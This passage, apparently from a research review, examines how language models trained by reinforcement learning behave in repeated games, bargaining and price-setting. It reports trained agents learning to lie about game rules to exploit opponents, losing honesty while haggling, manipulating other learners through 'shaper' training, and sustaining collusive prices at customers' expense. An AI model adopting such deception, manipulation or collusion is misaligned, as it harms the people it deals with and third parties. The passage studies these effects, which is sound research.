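Neither the IPD prompt nor the Split No-Comm prompt gives the number of rounds. A model could still learn it from training, since every game lasted ten rounds and the model could count the earlier rounds in its text. It might then learn to defect in round ten, and the habit might spread to earlier rounds. Piche and colleagues checked for this with games of random length and found no difference.

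Garcia Segura and colleagues' main experiment on naive learners also supports this. Their players played 20 rounds, but after the first round each prompt showed only the two moves from the round before. The players couldn't count rounds, so they couldn't wait until the end to defect. Both still learned to defect, and in five training runs with different random seeds, each player's average payoff was 1.00. In a variant, one player also saw how often each outcome had occurred so far in the game, so it could have worked out the round number. The payoffs were again 1.00 each.

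A finite game slightly weakens the incentive to cooperate, even for players who can't count the rounds, because cooperation in the last round can't be reciprocated. In Garcia Segura and colleagues' 20-round game, this raises the required degree of reciprocity from about 0.33 to 0.35, far too little to explain the result.

### Would two separate models do the same?

Piche and colleagues obtained all these naive results in self-play, with one adapter controlling both players. This leaves open whether sharing weights causes the collapse, since each training update from one player's experience immediately changes the other player too.

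Garcia Segura and colleagues started both players from the same Gemma-2-2B model but gave each its own adapter, trained with PPO on that player's rewards alone. Mutual defection therefore doesn't require shared weights. The adapters had rank 2, a sixteenth of the rank that Piche and colleagues used, so the change in behaviour required very few trainable parameters. The experiment also included a drift penalty, with a coefficient that started at 0.2. The reward scales differ too much for a direct comparison with 0.001, but evidently even a standard penalty can fail to keep the players cooperative.

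Piche and colleagues' prompt told the models to maximize their points, so the models might have become greedy partly because training made them follow that instruction better. Garcia Segura and colleagues' prompt listed the moves and payoffs and asked for a choice without giving that instruction, so their players learned to defect from the rewards alone.

Two separate learners can also end up in a bad equilibrium when neither is tempted to exploit the other. Garcia Segura and colleagues tested the stag hunt, in which both players earn 4 if they hunt a stag together. A player who hunts a hare earns 3 if the other hunts the stag and 1 if both hunt hares, while a lone stag hunter earns nothing. Hunting the stag is better whenever the other player does so more than half the time, so a player gains nothing by abandoning a reliable partner. Yet nine of ten pairs settled on hares, and each player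 in those pairs earned 1. Each learner improved its own reward given what the other was doing, but both ended up choosing the safer option, which left them worse off than hunting the stag together. The prisoner's dilemma has this problem too, and it adds the temptation to exploit a cooperator.

### How far the result reaches

Both experiments used small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters. Larger models might do better if they start out more reciprocal. When moves had their usual names, the larger models that Lekeas and Stamatopoulos tested cooperated with one another but almost never with a partner that always defected. If they also punished occasional defections as strongly as constant defection at the start of training, the theory predicts that naive training would preserve their cooperation for a time. But larger models might also learn faster that a particular partner is easy to exploit.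 These experiments can't show which effect would be stronger.

In the IPD, neither experiment let the models reason in writing before they moved. Reasoning can make untrained models either more or less cooperative, depending on the model and the game. It might also change what models learn from training. A model that writes only a single letter can only adjust how often it writes that letter, but one that first writes out what will happen if the other player retaliates might learn a general rule about repeated games. Reinforcement learning would still favour whichever reasoning led to higher rewards, including reasoning that led to greed against a partner who didn't punish it.

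The wording of the splitting games may have made reciprocity less likely. The Split No-Comm prompt describes the game as "multiple independent rounds", although points accumulate and players can react to earlier claims. This description could lead a model to treat each round separately, and in a single round claiming everything is the best choice. Reciprocity was still possible with this wording, since agents trained with Advantage Alignment, an opponent-shaping method, learned to punish greedy claims in the same game. But if the prompt had stressed the continuing relationship, the model might have been more reciprocal before naive training began.

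Finally, all these games had two players, so retaliation harms only the player who provoked it, which makes reciprocity as effective as it can be. In a larger group, as in the three-player donation game, retaliation also harms players who did nothing wrong, so greed may be harder to deter.

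## The same kind of learner against other opponents

In self-play, the opponent turns greedy along with the learner, so it's hard to tell whether naive training teaches greed as a fixed habit or teaches the most profitable reply to whichever opponent the learner meets. Keeping the learning rule and changing the opponent can distinguish the two. A fixed habit should develop against any opponent, whereas a learner that finds profitable replies should take everything from a partner who tolerates it and cooperate with one who retaliates.

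### Opponents that put up with greed

Piche and colleagues made this comparison in Trust-and-Split, the game in which players exchange messages about their rock-paper-scissors hands and then claim coins. Their learner, Qwen-2.5-7B, was trained only on its own reward. It faced two OpenAI models with frozen weights, GPT-5 nano, which is a small commercial model, and GPT-OSS-120B, which is an open model many times the learner's size and was set to low reasoning effort.

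In three runs against GPT-OSS-120B, the learner began to exploit its opponent after about 50 training steps. Against GPT-5 nano, it took about 150. The learner earned less than GPT-5 nano at first because it still had to learn how to play, but then it pulled ahead, and the gap kept widening as its reward rose and GPT-5 nano's fell. The difference between 50 and 150 steps may mean little, because Piche and colleagues did only one run against GPT-5 nano, which cost about $300 in fees and ran into OpenAI's rate limits.

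The learner also began making false statements. In example games against both opponents, it misstated which hand wins, claiming for instance that scissors beats rock. It then proposed a split that gave it the larger share, and both opponents accepted.

The payoffs explain why training would reinforce this. Suppose the learner holds the losing hand, so that a coin is worth 1 point to it and 10 to its opponent, and compare three ways to play:

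| Learner with the losing hand | Opponent's claim | Learner gets | Opponent gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admits it and claims nothing | 10 coins | 0 | 100 |
| Admits it and claims 10 coins | 10 coins | 5 | 50 |
| Convinces the opponent that it won and claims 10 coins | None | 10 | 0 |

Each step down the table brings the learner 5 points and costs the opponent 50. The learner's update contains only the 5.

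It's strange that GPT-OSS-120B fell for this lie, because anyone who knows rock-paper-scissors can see at once that scissors doesn't beat rock. A lie about a player's hand, by contrast, can go undetected until the game reveals both hands at the end of the round. GPT-OSS-120B used its reasoning for arithmetic and didn't check whether the other player might be deceiving it. It might have noticed the lie with more reasoning effort, so these runs show that the learner could exploit this model at this setting, but are much weaker evidence of what the model could do at its best.

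### An opponent that retaliates

The remaining opponent was a frozen agent that Piche and colleagues had already trained to reciprocate, using the opponent-shaping method Advantage Alignment. This agent leaves the coins to the player who values them more, but claims all ten after the other player has been greedy. Across eight seeds, the naive learner ended up cooperating with it.

A rough calculation shows why. Assume the opponent plays tit-for-tat and each player has the winning hand half the time. A cooperating learner averages 50 points per round, or 500 over ten rounds. A learner that always claims everything averages 52.5 in the first round and 27.5 in each of the other nine, for a total of 300. Piche and colleagues measured similar per-round averages, 49.9 for cooperative pairs and 27.5 for greedy ones.

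Full cooperation isn't quite the best reply, because a perfect learner would still claim all the coins in the last round, even with the losing hand. Doing so would add 2.5 points on average to a total of 500, so a learner could easily fail to discover it in training.

The game and the naive learning rule were the same in all these runs, so the opponent is the most likely reason for the difference. Naive training doesn't produce greed against every opponent. But the learner that cooperated hadn't become cooperative in general, because it had only learned what earns reward against one partner. Partners like that are not easy to produce, since two of the eight Advantage Alignment runs in this game ended in greed.

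### What freezing the opponent changes

When two agents learn at once, each one's opponent keeps changing, so researchers often keep the opponent fixed. Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026) did this in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, partly to keep the rewards for a given behaviour stable and partly because two agents that adapt to each other can settle into a bad equilibrium.

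A learner still has an incentive to exploit a frozen opponent. A naive update treats the opponent as fixed, which is accurate only if the opponent is frozen, but in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma the update favours defection whether the opponent is frozen or learning.

If anything, exploitation earns more against a frozen opponent. In self-play, a model that learns to defect soon meets an opponent that defects too, and its reward falls to 1 per round. A frozen opponent that always cooperates never learns to defect, so the model keeps earning 5 per round. This fits the widening gap between the learner and GPT-5 nano.

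A language model with frozen weights can still read what happened in earlier rounds and respond to it, as the reciprocating agent did. These responses during the game protect it. In Trust-and-Split, even slight reciprocity makes honest cooperation more profitable than open greed, so the two OpenAI models probably reacted very little to the learner's claims, or reacted in ways the learner could get around with its messages.

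The frozen runs therefore show that a moving target is not necessary for greed, since one learner and one tolerant partner are enough to produce it. The moving target does help explain why everyone ends up worse off, because that takes two players who both learn to be greedy.

### An opponent that steers the learning

The learner doesn't always find a profitable reply, though it has against each opponent so far. Garcia Segura and colleagues paired a naive learner with a *shaper*, an agent trained to influence how its opponent learns. Unlike LOLA, their method, ShapeLLM, doesn't need access to the opponent's weights or a formula for its updates.

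The shaper is trained over a longer horizon than the naive learner. The two agents play five 20-round games in a row, and the naive learner updates its weights after each game. The shaper updates only after all five, and training credits each of its moves with the rewards from all later rounds, including those in later games. A move that loses points in the first game can therefore still increase the shaper's total reward if it changes how the naive learner plays in the fourth. The shaper's prompt also includes a running count of how often each outcome has occurred across the five games, which lets it track the naive learner's habits as they change.

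The table gives average rewards per round after training. In Matching Pennies, one player wins a point if the two coins match and the other wins it if they differ. In Chicken, two drivers get 2 each if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. If neither swerves, both lose 5. The last row is a prisoner's dilemma in which the shaper, but not the naive learner, gets 6 instead of 3 for mutual cooperation.

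| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing a shaper |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPD | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching Pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |
| IPD with a bonus for the shaper | 1.00 each | 5.88 | 2.86 |

In Chicken, the naive learner still ends up playing a best reply, which is to swerve. Early in training, the shaper almost stops swerving, and against a driver who goes straight, swerving loses less than crashing. When two naive learners play each other, one also ends up swerving while the other goes straight, but which one swerves varies from run to run, so both average 2.

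The IPD result is much odder, because the naive learner earned 0.10 points per round when it could have earned at least 1 by always defecting. The shaper got nearly the maximum payoff of 4 in every round, and it did so in stages. Both players cooperated a lot at the start. The shaper then cut its cooperation sharply, held it for a while at a level that kept the other player cooperating, and finally reduced it towards zero.

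The naive learner probably kept cooperating because it defected too rarely to learn from defection, though Garcia Segura and colleagues didn't test this directly. The scores imply that by the end it defected in fewer than one round in a hundred. Each of its updates used about 100 rounds, so many updates would have contained no defections. The same weakness can keep a very cooperative model from discovering greed, but here another agent benefits from it.

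Starting out less cooperative did little to protect the naive learner from the shaper. When the researchers chose move labels that made the naive learner cooperate about 75%, 50% or 25% of the time at first, it ended with 0.01, 0.04 and 0.07 points per round, respectively. The shaper cooperated for longer with the less cooperative learners before exploiting them.

Shaping can also help both players. In the stag hunt, where most naive pairs got stuck hunting hares, the shaper led the learner to the better equilibrium in every run. In the IPD with a bonus, both players cooperated, although the naive learner would have gained a point in any round by defecting. This outcome depended on the shaper's incentives. Garcia Segura and colleagues also considered giving it the sum of both players' rewards, but that makes cooperation its best move whatever the other player does, and at the new equilibrium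 the shaper cooperates and the other player defects.

These experiments used one small model that chose between two moves and couldn't send messages. The researchers also tuned the shaper's training settings for different games and opponents, while the naive learner's stayed the same in every game except Matching Pennies. A real adversary might have to find suitable settings without many practice runs against its victim, and a learner that kept exploring might escape exploitation. Still, a naive learner can be exploited as well as exploit others, so "best response to whoever is there" fairly describes it only when the other player isn't steering what it learns.

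### Buyers and sellers

Once two parties agree on a sale, the price only divides a fixed gain between them, so greed reduces welfare only if it prevents a deal. Bargaining over a price is therefore not a prisoner's dilemma, but it also shows how a learner adapts to a frozen opponent, here with larger models that reason in writing.

In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as a buyer of Amazon products. The seller was a frozen copy of the same model, and the environment stopped it from selling below cost. The buyer's reward was its share of the gap between its budget and the seller's cost, or zero if there was no deal. The buyer lost a full point if it proposed a price above its budget.

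On products that it hadn't seen in training, the buyer did far better than larger untrained models facing the same seller:

| Buyer | Average reward | Deals closed | Share of the gain when a deal closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained 30B model | 0.77 | 92% | 84% |
| GPT-5.4, high reasoning effort | 0.40 | 92% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, about 1 trillion parameters | 0.34 | 91% | 37% |
| Same 30B model before training | 0.01 | 73% | 24% |

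The trained buyer closed more deals than it had before training, so the total gain from trade rose. But the seller's portion of the possible gain, calculated as the deal rate times the seller's share of each deal, fell from about 56% to 15%.

For a time during training, the buyer learned restraint because the seller refused deals. In the first 12 iterations, the buyer learned to open with much lower offers. Between iterations 12 and 20, it pushed for such low prices that the seller often walked away, and the deal rate hit its lowest point. The buyer then raised its opening offers a little, and the deal rate recovered. From iteration 30 it lowered them again, but about 90% of negotiations still ended in a deal. In one example, the buyer had a budget of $56 for a cologne that cost the seller $23.24. Before training, the model opened at $50 and went up to its full budget in its second offer.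 After training, it opened at $10 and bought the cologne for $30.

Liu and colleagues attribute the last phase to better persuasion. The buyer may also have learned what this particular seller would accept. They tested that by giving it GPT-5.4 as a seller, and its reward dropped to 0.41. GPT-5.4 as a buyer dropped by a similar proportion, from 0.40 to 0.18, so the new seller was probably just tougher and much of the skill carried over. (The exact numbers are doubtful. The same figure appears both as the average reward and as the share per completed deal, which can't be right when only 75% of negotiations ended in a deal. If 0.41 is the share per deal, the average reward is about 0.31, against about 0.17 for GPT-5.4.)

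The trained buyer's greed lost it some deals with the tougher seller. It closed 75% of deals, compared with 91% for GPT-5.4, so replacing GPT-5.4 with the trained model would raise the buyer's profit but reduce the number of completed trades by about a sixth. The original seller could also defend itself by holding firm. When its prompt told it to refuse almost every offer, the trained buyer's reward fell from 0.77 to 0.12.

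Training against a frozen opponent can also make a model a softer bargainer. Bergemann and colleagues first trained Qwen3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters to imitate skilled negotiations, then trained them by GRPO against a frozen GPT-4.1. Both models bargained less hard after the second stage. As a buyer, the 8B model's share of the gain per deal fell from 41% to 20%, about where it had been before any training. Bergemann and colleagues attribute this to the reward, which gave nothing for walking away and so favoured closing deals.

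That fits with learning a profitable reply for the 14B seller, whose deal rate rose from 49% to 99%, more than making up for a smaller share of each deal. Learning a profitable reply doesn't explain the 8B buyer, whose average profit per negotiation fell even if we assume it closed every deal after training. Up to 1.5 of the 2.5 points available in each negotiation were for well-formed and consistent moves, so profit was only part of what training maximized, and the buyer evidently missed some of the profit it could have made.

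GPT-4.1, GPT-5 nano and GPT-OSS-120B are old models by late 2026. The most recent opponents are in *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?* (Tabacof and Joglekar, 2026), which trained Google's Gemma 4 models as sellers against frozen GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4-mini, then tested them on Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. The models negotiated contracts with seven to ten terms. Some terms mattered more to one side than to the other, so a good deal could make both better off.

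With the lower of the two main learning rates, the 12B and 31B sellers improved, but 88% and 93% of their gains came out of the buyer's share, and total welfare didn't detectably change. With the same selfish reward and a learning rate three times as high, the buyers lost only about half as much as the sellers gained, and welfare rose. Tabacof and Joglekar trained each size only once at each rate, so chance could account for some of the difference.

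So more recent models can still lose ground to a much smaller trained one. But these buyers were instructed that any deal above their minimum was better than none, and each negotiation was separate, so a buyer could not punish a greedy seller in a later round. None of these experiments tested a current model playing ten rounds of Trust-and-Split at full reasoning effort. Such a model would have both the opportunity and a reason to retaliate.

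## Bargaining and pricing agents trained by reinforcement learning

When both sides of a market learn at once, neither can exploit a tolerant partner for long. In experiments from 2026, buyers and sellers who learned together closed fewer deals than before training, so they had less to share. Firms that learned pricing at the same time earned about 30% less than they could have by keeping prices high, which benefited their customers.

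### Buyers and sellers who learn together

Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, trained Qwen3-8B to haggle over everyday goods. The seller has a lowest acceptable price and the buyer a highest one. The buyer's limit is always above the seller's, so any price between the two limits benefits both. In each round, both players submit a price and a short message at the same time. If the buyer's bid is at least as high as the seller's ask, they trade at the price halfway between. If they haven't agreed after four rounds, neither gets anything.

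On a price scale from 0 (the seller's limit) to 1 (the buyer's limit), a price of 0.5 splits the gain equally. The total gain is 1 if there is a deal and 0 if there isn't, so average welfare is the share of bargains that end in a deal.

In some bargains, one or both players knew only the range of the other's possible price limits. This didn't have to prevent a deal. For a kilogram of rice, the seller's minimum price was between $1.20 and $2.10 and the buyer's maximum was between $2.10 and $3.00, so players who knew only these ranges could still tell that $2.10 was acceptable to both.

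Miceli-Barone and colleagues first trained one side against a frozen, untrained copy of the model. The reward was the trained side's share of the gain. They used GRPO and CISPO, a related algorithm that limits large updates differently. GPT-5.2 then scored each player's honesty about its limit from 0 (outright lies) to 4 (helpful even against its own interest). The table shows the changes in bargains where the trained side knew both players' limits, as it had in training.

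| Trained side | Algorithm | Change in price | Change in trained side's honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buyer | GRPO | −0.45 | −0.35 |
| Buyer | CISPO | −0.46 | −0.36 |
| Seller | GRPO | +0.35 | −0.44 |
| Seller | CISPO | +0.47 | −0.72 |

The CISPO seller, the greedier of the two, pushed the average price to 1.025, slightly more than the most the buyer should have paid. Its deal rate fell by 28 percentage points, compared with 13 for the GRPO seller, and its own reward rose by only 0.18, compared with 0.31.

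In self-play, the same adapter controlled both players. The trained model bargained harder in both roles, but its effect was two to three times as large as a seller than as a buyer. When two trained copies met, the price moved clearly in the seller's favour in six of the eight combinations of algorithm and information. They also closed fewer deals. With CISPO, when only the buyer knew both limits, welfare fell from 0.90 to 0.83, with the buyer losing 0.22 and the seller gaining 0.15.

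The largest welfare loss that the paper's appendix reports for two trained players is 0.08. The main text reports a loss of up to 0.14 for self-play, but according to the appendix, that was the loss when the model trained by self-play acted as the seller against an untrained buyer.

The honesty scores also need careful reading, because the judge may partly have been scoring the offers. In one example, a bag of salt was worth at least $4.52 to the seller and at most $6.17 to the buyer. Before training, the buyer opened by bidding its full $6.17, the seller asked for $5.50, and they traded at $5.84. After self-play with CISPO, the buyer bid $5.50 and the seller asked for $7.00, and in the next round they traded at $6.50. The opening messages were almost equally bland in both games, but the seller's honesty score fell from 2 to 0. Some untrained sellers also received slightly lower honesty scores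 when they faced a trained buyer.

Selfish incentives can't explain why the trained buyer in that example took a 33-cent loss, since it could have refused the deal and lost nothing. They better explain the seller's high ask, because a seller can gain a lot from an untrained buyer that opens at its own limit.

Part of the overreach could also come from how Miceli-Barone and colleagues calculated advantages. They replaced the rewards in each group of 16 games with ranks from 1 (worst) to 16 (best). Suppose the seller makes its usual demand in eight games and earns 0.50 in each. In the other eight it demands more, earning 0.60 in six games and losing the deal in two. The tougher demand earns 0.45 on average, less than the usual one. But its average rank is 10.5 and the usual demand's is 6.5, so training makes the tougher demand more frequent. When the researchers trained the buyer without ranks,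 its effect on the price shrank by 0.06 to 0.09, though it also earned slightly less. They don't report the same check for self-play.

Each bargain was also one-shot. The players could refuse an offer, but they had no memory of earlier bargains, so they couldn't reciprocate across games, for example by punishing a seller who had been greedy. The result therefore doesn't show whether repeated dealings would have restrained them.

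### When sellers' cooperation hurts customers

Firms that set prices face the same rivals repeatedly. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, trained small language models on a pricing game that economists had already used to study algorithms. Two firms sell similar products that cost $1 to make. Each period they set prices at the same time, and the cheaper firm gets more customers, but not all of them. The competitive price, which both firms charge in the game's one-period Nash equilibrium, is about $1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would charge about $1.93.

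The demand formula gives the following profits when each firm picks one of those two prices, with the profit from mutual competition set to 1:

| | Rival charges $1.93 | Rival charges $1.47 |
|---|---|---|
| **Charge $1.93** | 1.51, 1.51 | 0.53, 1.65 |
| **Charge $1.47** | 1.65, 0.53 | 1, 1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. A high price is the cooperative move, and undercutting is defection.

For customers, however, the firms' cooperation is a cartel. When both prices rise from the competitive to the monopoly level, customers lose about 1.7 times as much as the firms gain, by the standard measure of consumer surplus for this demand formula. Measuring welfare as the sum of the players' rewards leaves out this loss, because the customers aren't players. So greedy agents are not always bad for society, since customers are better off when two firms' agents keep undercutting each other, even if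 the firms earn less.

Greed had no such benefit in the bargaining experiment. When a sale fell through, the buyer and the seller both got nothing, and no third party gained from it.

### Forcing a price cut

High prices alone don't show that firms are cooperating in a stable way. Two firms might both charge $2 because each will retaliate if the other cuts its price, or because each has learned to charge $2 regardless of what the other does. In the second case, either firm could undercut the other without facing retaliation.

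To tell these cases apart, Tran and Yu copy a running market, including its price history and future random seeds. In the copy, they force one firm to cut its price by 10% for one period. They let both versions run and compare the rival's prices. Because the two versions share their random draws, any difference should come from the cut. For example, if both firms charge $1.81 and one drops to $1.63, a rival that matches the cut will charge $1.63 in the next period of the copy and $1.81 in the original, a response of $1 for each dollar of the cut.

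When one firm cuts its price, the other's most profitable price for that period also falls, usually by about 40 cents for each dollar of the cut in this game, so a rival that lowers its price in response isn't necessarily retaliating. Tran and Yu therefore count high prices as enforced only if the rival responds by more than that and the firm that made the first cut loses money over nine periods.

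### Three kinds of rival

Most of the runs used Qwen3-0.6B, a much smaller model than those in the other experiments. Before training, it typically charged $8.60 and made almost no sales. Tran and Yu trained it with GRPO on games of 16 periods, with no penalty for drifting from the original model. In some runs, the reward for each price included later profits, with a discount factor of 0.9. In others the discount factor was 0, so only the current period's profit counted.

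They trained it against a copy of itself, against a program playing tit-for-tat, and against a program that cheats. The tit-for-tat program starts at the monopoly price and then charges whatever the model charged last. The cheater also charges the monopoly price, but from the third period on it undercuts by 10% to 25% about half the time. After training, Tran and Yu paired each model with a copy of itself. These are the results for the first training seed:

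| Training opponent | Discount factor | Usual price | Response to a 10% cut | Effect of the cut on profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of itself | 0.9 | $1.50 | 0.00 | −0.08 |
| Copy of itself | 0 | $1.47 | 0.03 | −0.19 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.9 | $2.00 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0 | $1.48 | 0.02 | −0.16 |
| Cheater | 0.9 | $2.00 | 1.00 | −0.18 |
| Cheater | 0 | $1.50 | 0.03 | −0.17 |

In self-play, the model learned to add a fixed amount to its cost and ignore its rival, which is the pricing equivalent of always defecting. The price cut loses money here only because the firm was already charging close to the most profitable price.

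Giving agents credit for later profits made almost no difference in self-play. This makes sense because an agent's price can't affect its later profits if the rival's next price doesn't depend on it. A larger Qwen model and a small Llama model also ended near the competitive price. But Qwen3-0.6B hadn't learned to compete in general. When Tran and Yu multiplied all costs and values by ten, it still added 50 cents to its cost, though the competitive margin was now $4.73, and it earned about a ninth of the competitive profit.

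Against a tit-for-tat rival, the model that got credit for later profits kept its price at the monopoly level, because the rival matched every cut one period later. The model without that credit undercut the rival and ended near the competitive price. The gradient argument predicts both results.

The patient model learned to avoid price cuts that would provoke retaliation, but it did not learn to retaliate itself. Two copies of it charged $2.00 and earned 1.5 times the competitive profit, yet if one cut its price, the other did not retaliate. The tit-for-tat program never cuts first, so every price cut the model had seen in training was a response to its own. Qwen3-1.7B and Llama-3.2-1B also charged high prices against tit-for-tat, but copies of each model slowly undercut each other until their prices fell below the competitive level.

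The model trained against the cheater learned to copy its rival's last price. This raises its profit immediately, because the cheater usually returns to a high price after cheating, while the model, having matched the cut, charges less or at most the same. When paired with itself, the model plays tit-for-tat, so training it to profit from a cheater also gave it a way to punish cheating.

This worked in only some runs. In seven of nine seeds, copies charged $2.00 and fully matched a 10% price cut. The cut lost money in four of those seeds, though only narrowly in two, and was profitable in the other three. In the remaining two seeds, the copies drove each other's prices down to about cost. Other models trained against the same cheater did no better, and three of nine pairs enforced high prices.

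Even the successful pairs deterred only large price cuts. A firm that cuts its price by 10% from $2.00 gains 0.395 times one period's competitive profit. In the next period, the rival copies the cut while the first firm returns to $2.00 and loses 0.434 in the same units. If the firms keep alternating between the two prices, the cut is unprofitable only when the discount factor is above 0.91. Cuts of 5% or less were generally profitable even when the rival matched them, partly because $2.00 is above the monopoly price, so both firms earn more at a slightly lower price.

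### Strategies the models hardly ever tried

No language model discovered on its own that a price war would stop the cheater from cheating for the next ten periods. To start one, the model had to respond to a price cut by charging at least 10 cents less than both the competitive price and the cheater's price. A price war cost about a quarter of one period's competitive profit, but over a whole game, starting one after each cheat earned about 5% more than matching the cheater's price.

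Tran and Yu argue that the models missed this because reinforcement learning strengthens what a model already tries. In each of the nine main runs, the model started a price war only 5 to 23 times in about 40,000 replies to a cheat, which was too rare for training to reinforce it. The delay in the benefit doesn't explain the failure, because early in a game a war would have raised the model's later earnings by about one period's competitive profit compared with matching, giving it a large positive advantage.

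Bigger models didn't experiment more sensibly. Four untrained Qwen models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters started a war twice in 31,543 replies.

A further problem is that GRPO makes no update when all the games in a group are identical, because every advantage is then zero. By the end of the tit-for-tat runs, every group consisted of identical games.

The zero updates aren't the main reason the models failed to learn the price war, however. PPO doesn't take its baseline from a group, so it can still update when all the games earn the same reward. Tran and Yu used PPO to train three models against the cheater, and those models also learned to match price cuts and rarely entered a price war.

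In a more direct test, Tran and Yu replaced one in ten of the model's replies to cheating with a price war and updated the model as if it had chosen that price. The model learned the strategy in all four seeds, and by the end it chose war in 30% to 58% of its own replies. The cheater then cheated 2.4 times per game instead of 6.8. The model didn't learn the strategy when they left the forced wars out of the update. It also didn't learn it with a discount factor of 0, because a war pays off only later.

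Even after learning the price war, most of these models were not good at defending a high price. In three of the four seeds, copies fought only in situations like those where the researchers had forced wars, such as after a cut from the monopoly price. When the other firm cut its price by 10% from their usual $2.00, they matched the cut once and let the other firm profit from it.

### Incentives or limited exploration?

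These results add a second explanation to the one based on incentives, which is that naive learners turn greedy because greed raises each learner's own reward unless its opponent reciprocates strongly enough. The second explanation is that learners settle on whatever works best among the few behaviors they try, and may never find out that something else would work better.

Incentives and limited exploration are compatible explanations in many cases. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a model can defect by outputting one letter, so a model that samples its moves will usually try defecting by chance. Incentives then make defection more common. A model is less likely to discover a consistent habit of punishing defection by chance, especially if it starts with little reciprocity. Limited exploration may therefore help explain why self-play doesn't add the reciprocity that would make cooperation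 worthwhile.

When a profitable change is available but rarely sampled, the model should drift towards it if incentives alone explain its behaviour, but stay where it is if limited exploration does. Tran and Yu report two results of this kind, and both favour limited exploration.

First, when the cheaters cheated more often, price wars would have earned 9% to 19% more than any alternative, a much larger reward than in the main experiment. The models still didn't learn to wage them any more readily. Instead, they gave up on high prices and charged the competitive price.

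In the second, Tran and Yu took a model that had learned to match the cheater's cuts and gave it 50 more rounds of training in self-play. A firm could have gained by cutting the $2.00 price by a few per cent, so naive training should have started to lower prices. But the copies kept charging $2.00, because every game in every group was the same and the rewards therefore gave no signal for changing the model. Limited exploration can thus protect cooperation as well as prevent it, much as Garcia Segura and colleagues found with players that cooperated in 99% of rounds.

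But incentives explain some behavior that exploration can't. The model could try the same prices against tit-for-tat at any discount factor, yet it kept prices high only when the discount factor gave weight to later profits. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that tried every option would still learn to defect against a partner that never retaliated.

It would be useful to test forced retaliation in self-play. This should help two naive learners cooperate if limited exploration is the main obstacle, but it may not if the main obstacle is incentives, because punishing a partner benefits the punisher only if the partner then behaves better. Tran and Yu forced price wars only against a cheater programmed to back down, so their success doesn't show what would happen in self-play.

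### Q-learners that keep prices high

Learners that played this pricing game before language models often cooperated. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had Q-learners set prices against each other without communicating. The learners usually settled on prices somewhat below the monopoly level and well above the competitive one. If one cut its price, the other retaliated for a while, and then both gradually raised their prices again. Cooperation was still substantial with three or four firms.

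Tran and Yu repeated this with 100 pairs of Q-learners and ran their own test on them. After one firm made its most profitable price cut, its rival lowered its own price by 1.3 times as much, and the first firm's cut lost money. So naive learners can find and keep a punishment strategy in the same game where the language models learned a fixed markup.

Exploration is one obvious difference between Q-learners and language models. A Q-learner starts by choosing prices at random, so it tries all of them, even ones that look foolish. Learning this way took hundreds of thousands of periods in Calvano and colleagues' experiments, and Tran and Yu ran their Q-learners for 2.5 million. Against the cheater, 49 of 50 Q-learners found the price war when they had about 30 times as much experience as the language models. When their experience was closer to the language models', only one in 50 did.

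The learning rule matters too. Arslan, Kim and Xiao (2026), in *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents*, used policy gradient to train a language model with half a billion parameters on the same pricing game. The model never reached high prices backed by an apparent threat of punishment. A simple table of numbers trained by policy gradient didn't either, but the same table trained by Q-learning did, so the language model's size or tendencies can't be the only obstacle. As in the prisoner's dilemma, part of the reason may be that Q-learners keep estimates for prices they have stopped charging. *Algorithmic collusion with endogenous exploration* (2023) cites work by John Asker and colleagues that traces Q-learners' high prices to updating only the estimate for the price just charged.

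Economists disagree about whether the threat of punishment keeps the Q-learners' prices high. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) disputes this, citing a test in which Calvano and colleagues paired trained Q-learners with new partners. The Q-learners' extra profit fell from 85% to about 20% of the possible gain, then partly recovered as they kept learning, so what they had learned before the switch worked mainly with the partner they had trained with. Tran and Yu also found that Q-learners cut their prices sharply after a rival *raised* its price. A firm defending a cartel would have no reason to do that, so the Q-learners may be reacting to any break in the usual pattern.

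Arslan and colleagues found that prices can rise even when punishment is impossible. They combined their language model with a Q-learning table that set the prices, and either kept the same two agents together or shuffled them among several partners. Keeping them together raised average profits over training by 27% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly levels. The effect was at least as strong when the agents couldn't see each other's prices, and so couldn't detect or punish a price cut. One possible reason is that two agents that always meet learn from the same run of good and bad periods, so their estimates rise together.

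McAvoy and colleagues found the reverse for gradient learners in the prisoner's dilemma, which cooperated more when they kept changing partners. Who benefits is also different in a market, where a platform might lower prices for customers by shuffling its sellers' pricing agents. A regulator who looked only for retaliation would miss some of the markets where customers were paying too much.

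## Changes to training that alter the outcome

If models turn greedy because naive training credits each move only with the mover's own reward, changing how moves are credited should change the outcome. Training against opponents that make greed unprofitable should also change it. Researchers have tried changing the rewards, the update rules and the training partners, and each approach has produced cooperation in some games. The resulting agents differ a lot in how well they cope with a greedy partner.

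### Sharing the reward

The most direct change is to reward each player with the sum of both players' points. In the IPD, a player who cooperates then gets 6 if the other player cooperates and 5 if it defects, while a player who defects gets 5 and 2, respectively. Cooperation is better either way, so the dilemma disappears.

Piche and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B on Trust-and-Split with summed rewards and the same algorithm as in the naive runs. Pairs of these agents earned 49.9 points each per round, almost the maximum of 50, whereas greedy pairs earned 27.5. So the model could learn to exchange honest messages and leave the coins to the player who valued them more, and it tried this often enough in training for the algorithm to reinforce it. Lack of skill or exploration is therefore unlikely to explain why the naive agents turned greedy.

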